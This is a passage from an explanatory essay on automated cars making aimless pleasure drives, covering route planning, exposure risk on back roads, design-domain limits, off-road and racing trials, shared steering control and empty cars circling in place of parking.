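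Changing the plan itself is easy. If the passenger asks 70 minutes into a two-hour drive to go to the sea instead, the planner can search for a new route that fits the remaining 50 minutes. Passengers will probably make more of these requests on aimless drives, but they also change their minds on trips with a destination.

### When having no destination affects safety

A car doesn't need a destination to brake for a cyclist, so for most of a drive, choosing the route and driving safely are separate problems.

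Choosing a route and driving it aren't completely separate. A driver who knows the next turn moves into the correct lane early. If an aimless car chose its direction only on reaching each junction, it would have to change lanes late or stop in moving traffic to choose. Engineers can avoid this by having the planner always choose the next few minutes of the route in advance, even if it chooses at random.

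Passengers' wishes can also affect how the car drives, such as when they want to go slowly past a view. A car doing 30 km/h on a road where everyone else does 80 may tempt the drivers behind to overtake before a bend. A passenger may also ask to stop where it isn't safe. In both cases, the software needs to put the rules about other road users above the passenger's enjoyment, as in the rulebooks that rank safety above comfort.

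Having no destination makes driving safer in one respect, because there is less reason to carry on when in doubt. On a trip to the airport, there is a reason to drive through standing water if a detour would make the passenger miss their flight. A car with no destination can turn round at the first sign of a flood without making anyone late. Its planner could also avoid roadworks, storms and stadium crowds from the start, because any other road will do. This only helps if the software recognises the hazard in time.

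### More miles on back roads

The choice of route also determines a car's exposure, meaning how many miles it drives in each kind of condition. People who drive for pleasure often prefer winding country roads. Suppose back roads are five times as risky per mile as city streets. These rates are invented, and the city rate is set at 1. If a share *p* of a driver's miles is on back roads, the average risk per mile is

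(1 − p) × 1 + p × 5 = 1 + 4p.

The driver's average risk per mile is 1.08 when 2 per cent of the miles are on back roads and 2.2 when 30 per cent are. The risk has doubled, although they drive just as well as before on each kind of road.

For an automated car, the change could be larger, because it may have had much less training and testing on back roads. Suppose its software has half the human risk on city streets but four times the human risk on back roads:

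| Share of miles on back roads | Human driver | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 6.35 |

This car is about 18 per cent safer than the human on the first mix of roads and nearly three times as dangerous on the second. The car and the human are equally safe when about 3 per cent of the miles are on back roads. So even an excellent record from city taxis wouldn't show that the same software is fit for a tour of the mountains. The software could also compare better with humans on country roads than in cities, if it handles those roads better than people who speed on them late at night. Waymo's published crash comparison covers five urban areas, so it can't show which is true.

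Risk per mile also leaves out the miles that people wouldn't otherwise have driven. Someone who wants an outing, unlike someone with a medical appointment, could stay at home or go for a walk. In *No particular place to go*, based on answers from 1,682 people in Northern California, Cao, Mokhtarian and Handy argue that society would benefit if people satisfied more of their desire for travel by walking or cycling. An automated car might lead people to drive more instead, because it makes a long drive less tiring.

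### Leaving the operational design domain

A planner can keep a car with no destination inside its operational design domain by excluding every road outside it, but in a small domain the passenger will soon notice the limit. Waymo's Los Angeles area covered 210 square miles before the company extended it in November 2026. A circle of that size has a circumference of about 51 miles, so a car averaging 25 miles per hour could drive around the edge in about two hours. A passenger who took such drives every weekend would quickly run out of new roads.

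If the company extends the domain into the countryside, the car will meet conditions that are rare in town. A paved lane may turn into a dirt track without a clear boundary, and a winter storm may leave the map out of date. A track that is firm in June can be muddy in March, so a fixed boundary on the map may not keep the car on ground it can handle.

Remote assistance is another problem in the countryside, because it needs a phone connection. If a car requests help on average once every 100 miles and drives 20 miles through a valley without coverage, it has about an 18 per cent chance of needing help there and getting none. It should still be able to stop safely, but a stop that counts as a minimal risk condition could leave a passenger stranded on a mountain track at dusk, with no steering wheel and no phone signal. A planner could limit how long the car goes without coverage, but this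 would rule out some of the most attractive routes.

Trips with a destination can involve these difficulties too. A vet visiting a remote farm, for example, has to use the same lanes. Pleasure drivers may just reach the limits of a domain more often because they look for unfamiliar places.

### Driving off road

Some pleasure driving, such as driving over rocks or through sand, also requires different handling. DARPA, the American military's research agency, has tested automated driving on such terrain in its RACER programme, using vehicles with nobody on board.

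Off road, the software has to estimate how hard each patch of ground is to cross, then compare many possible paths. Braking for anything solid isn't enough, because tall grass can look like a wall in lidar data even though a car can drive through it, and a ditch can wreck a car without being a solid obstacle.

In RACER's first experiment, held in the Californian desert in 2022, the vehicles made more than 40 runs of about two miles each, at just under 20 miles per hour. DARPA reported that they had trouble identifying and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds. By late 2023, teams in Texas were covering courses of 3 to 10 miles on ground they hadn't seen before. Their vehicles drove more than 150 miles in total and reached top speeds of about 30 miles per hour.

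This is real progress in driving over ground that nobody had mapped in detail for the vehicles. But even if there had been no serious failure in 150 miles, the developers could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that such failures happen less than once every 50 miles. A military vehicle with nobody on board can also take knocks that would be unacceptable in a car carrying a family.

### Racing and drifting

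Automated racing cars have gone much faster. In October 2021, university teams in the Indy Autonomous Challenge ran their cars one at a time around the Indianapolis Motor Speedway, and the Technical University of Munich won with a two-lap average of about 136 miles per hour. In Las Vegas in January 2022, pairs of cars took turns overtaking each other at up to about 170 miles per hour, until the Munich car spun in the final.

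The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League raced four cars together in its first final in April 2024. According to press accounts, one car spun and the officials showed a yellow flag, which forbids overtaking. The cars behind then stopped, because passing the stationary car would have counted as overtaking. This is much like the problem of the solid white line and the broken-down van, but on a track with no pedestrians, no oncoming traffic and far fewer rules than a city street. At Suzuka in Japan that November, one of the league's cars crashed while warming up its tyres for a race against a human driver.

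Cold tyres are a problem because a car near its limit depends on exactly how much grip it has. In a drift, the driver deliberately goes beyond that limit by making the rear tyres slide, then points the front wheels the other way and uses the accelerator to control the angle of the slide. Too much power spins the car, and too little ends the drift, so the controller needs a good model of how sliding tyres behave.

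Researchers at Stanford University demonstrated this in 2019 with a converted DeLorean that drifted round a winding course about a kilometre long. *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (Djeumou, Goh and colleagues, 2023) describes a tyre model, trained on less than three minutes of driving, that was used to make a Toyota Supra drift at up to 45 miles per hour. In 2024, Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute showed two automated Supras drifting together, one close behind the other. These runs also took place on closed tracks. The published videos show successes, so they give little idea of how often attempts fail.

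Toyota hopes such software could one day help ordinary drivers control a skid on ice or snow. That would improve safety, but skilful handling doesn't solve most of the problems of driving quickly on a public road. On a narrow mountain road, for example, the tyres might allow about 83 km/h on dry asphalt around a bend with a radius of 60 metres. But if a rock wall limits the view to 40 metres and the road is too narrow for two cars to pass, a car must be able to stop within half that distance, 20 metres, in case another is coming towards it. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can safely do only 49 km/h.

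A car that can drift perfectly still has to take that bend at 49 km/h. Racetrack organisers remove this limit by making every car go the same way and warning of obstacles. Racing results are therefore good evidence that software can control a car near the limits of its tyres, but very little evidence that it can share a road with cyclists and sheep.

### If the pleasure is in the steering

Some people take a mountain road for the pleasure of driving it, and a car that drove it for them would remove their reason for going. Matthew Crawford, a philosopher who has also worked as a motorcycle mechanic, defends this pleasure in *Why We Drive* (2020). He values driving as a skill in which people act for themselves and answer for the results, and he fears that automation will make them passive. On this view, asking a car to do your pleasure driving is like hiring someone to play tennis for you,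 and better software wouldn't change that.

This argument is convincing for people who enjoy steering, but people also enjoy drives for other reasons. Mokhtarian (2007) lists pride in skilful control alongside curiosity, escape, exposure to the environment, and the sensation of speed or just movement. A passenger can experience most of these. Mokhtarian and Salomon's list of undirected travel includes amusement park rides, whose riders don't control anything.

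Even the daily commute has value apart from the driving. In Access Magazine, the Bay Area researchers reported that workers' ideal commute averaged just over 16 minutes one way, and that only 3 per cent wanted a commute of two minutes or less. Some people used the time to be alone, listen to the radio or change their frame of mind between home and work, and they could still do all of this in a car that drove itself.

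In the French survey, Papon and Meissonnier found that car drivers were less likely than public transport passengers to call an ordinary trip pleasant, after allowing for differences such as its length and purpose. Motorcyclists were much more likely to do so. Crawford could reply that a crowded road to work is a poor test of driving for pleasure, and that the finding about motorcyclists supports him. He could also point to the Bay Area survey, where people who agreed with "I'd rather have someone else do the driving" tended to be more worried and nervous about travel. The link was fairly weak, but it suggests that people who love driving won't be the first to give it up.

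### Sharing control

Engineers can also let the driver keep steering and have the software help. The simplest form of shared control mixes the two inputs:

steering angle = (1 − k) × driver's angle + k × software's angle

If k is 0, the driver has full control, and if k is 1, the software does. Mixing works well when both steer along much the same path. But suppose a fallen branch is in the middle of the road. The driver steers 10 degrees left to go round it, the software steers 10 degrees right, and k is one half. The two average to zero, so the car drives straight into the branch, although either could have avoided it alone.

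Another method leaves the driver in full control until the car is about to enter a dangerous state, and only then corrects the steering or brakes. Toyota has developed a version called Guardian. This method sensibly gives the job of monitoring to software, because people get bored when they have to watch a machine drive for hours.

The designers still have to decide when the software should step in. If a driver approaches the blind mountain bend at 60 km/h, the software could brake to 49, but some drivers would see that as interfering with the driving they came for. If the software doesn't brake, the driver of an oncoming car bears part of the risk. Improving the software doesn't remove this choice. People driving on a closed track could reasonably choose a looser setting than people on a public road.

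One car could also offer both shared control and fully automated driving. Its owner could let the car drive to work on Monday, then drive it with shared control on Sunday. This wouldn't work in a car without a steering wheel, such as Tesla's Cybercab.

### Empty cars that circle

Cars may also drive aimlessly with nobody on board. Adam Millard-Ball pointed out in *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem* (2019) that a driverless car doesn't have to park near its owner's destination. It can go home, find free parking further away, or drive around until the owner wants it back, which may be cheaper than parking where parking is expensive.

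An empty car that circles instead of parking costs its owner less per hour the slower it drives. Suppose energy and wear cost 10 cents a mile and parking costs 3 dollars an hour. Circling at 20 miles per hour costs 2 dollars an hour, and at 5 miles per hour it costs 50 cents. The owner therefore saves money when traffic is bad. Millard-Ball used game theory to show that such cars would have an incentive to create congestion together, even without communicating. In his traffic simulation of downtown San Francisco, about 2,000 of them slowed traffic to less than 2 miles per hour. He recommended charging vehicles for the time they occupy the street, whether parked or moving, as well as for distance or energy use.

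These results come from a model and from assumptions about what owners would do. They apply best to private cars, because a taxi company would rather its cars look for passengers. In late 2026, Tesla was only beginning to offer the Cybercab for personal use, so nobody could yet observe how large numbers of private owners would behave.

Empty cruising is easy to automate because the software has a clear objective, to keep costs low until the owner calls, and can use any streets inside the domain. But the car may hold up other traffic even when it drives well. This problem is specific to driverless cars, since a human driver who circles the block gives up their own time. The remedy is a charge or a rule rather than better driving software.

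### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to compare the safety of automated cars on trips with and without a destination. The travel surveys record what people do on foot or in cars they drive themselves. The racing and off-road programmes test handling, and the taxi companies publish crash rates for all their trips together. The view that a destination makes little difference to moment-to-moment safety is therefore based on how the software works, not on measurements.

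A taxi company could test whether automated cars do worse without a destination by offering wandering rides and comparing them with ordinary ones on the same roads, at the same times and in the same weather. Without that matching, the comparison would mostly measure the difference between back roads and city streets. If the cars still did worse on wandering rides, engineers would have reason to look at late lane changes, sudden passenger requests and stops in awkward places.

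It would take a long time to learn from crashes whether wandering rides are as safe as other rides. If 1 per cent of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 had been on wandering rides, with the same crash rate as the rest, those rides would have included about two injury crashes, far too few for a comparison. Waymo would find out sooner by counting instances of hard braking, requests for remote assistance and passenger requests that the car accepted too late.
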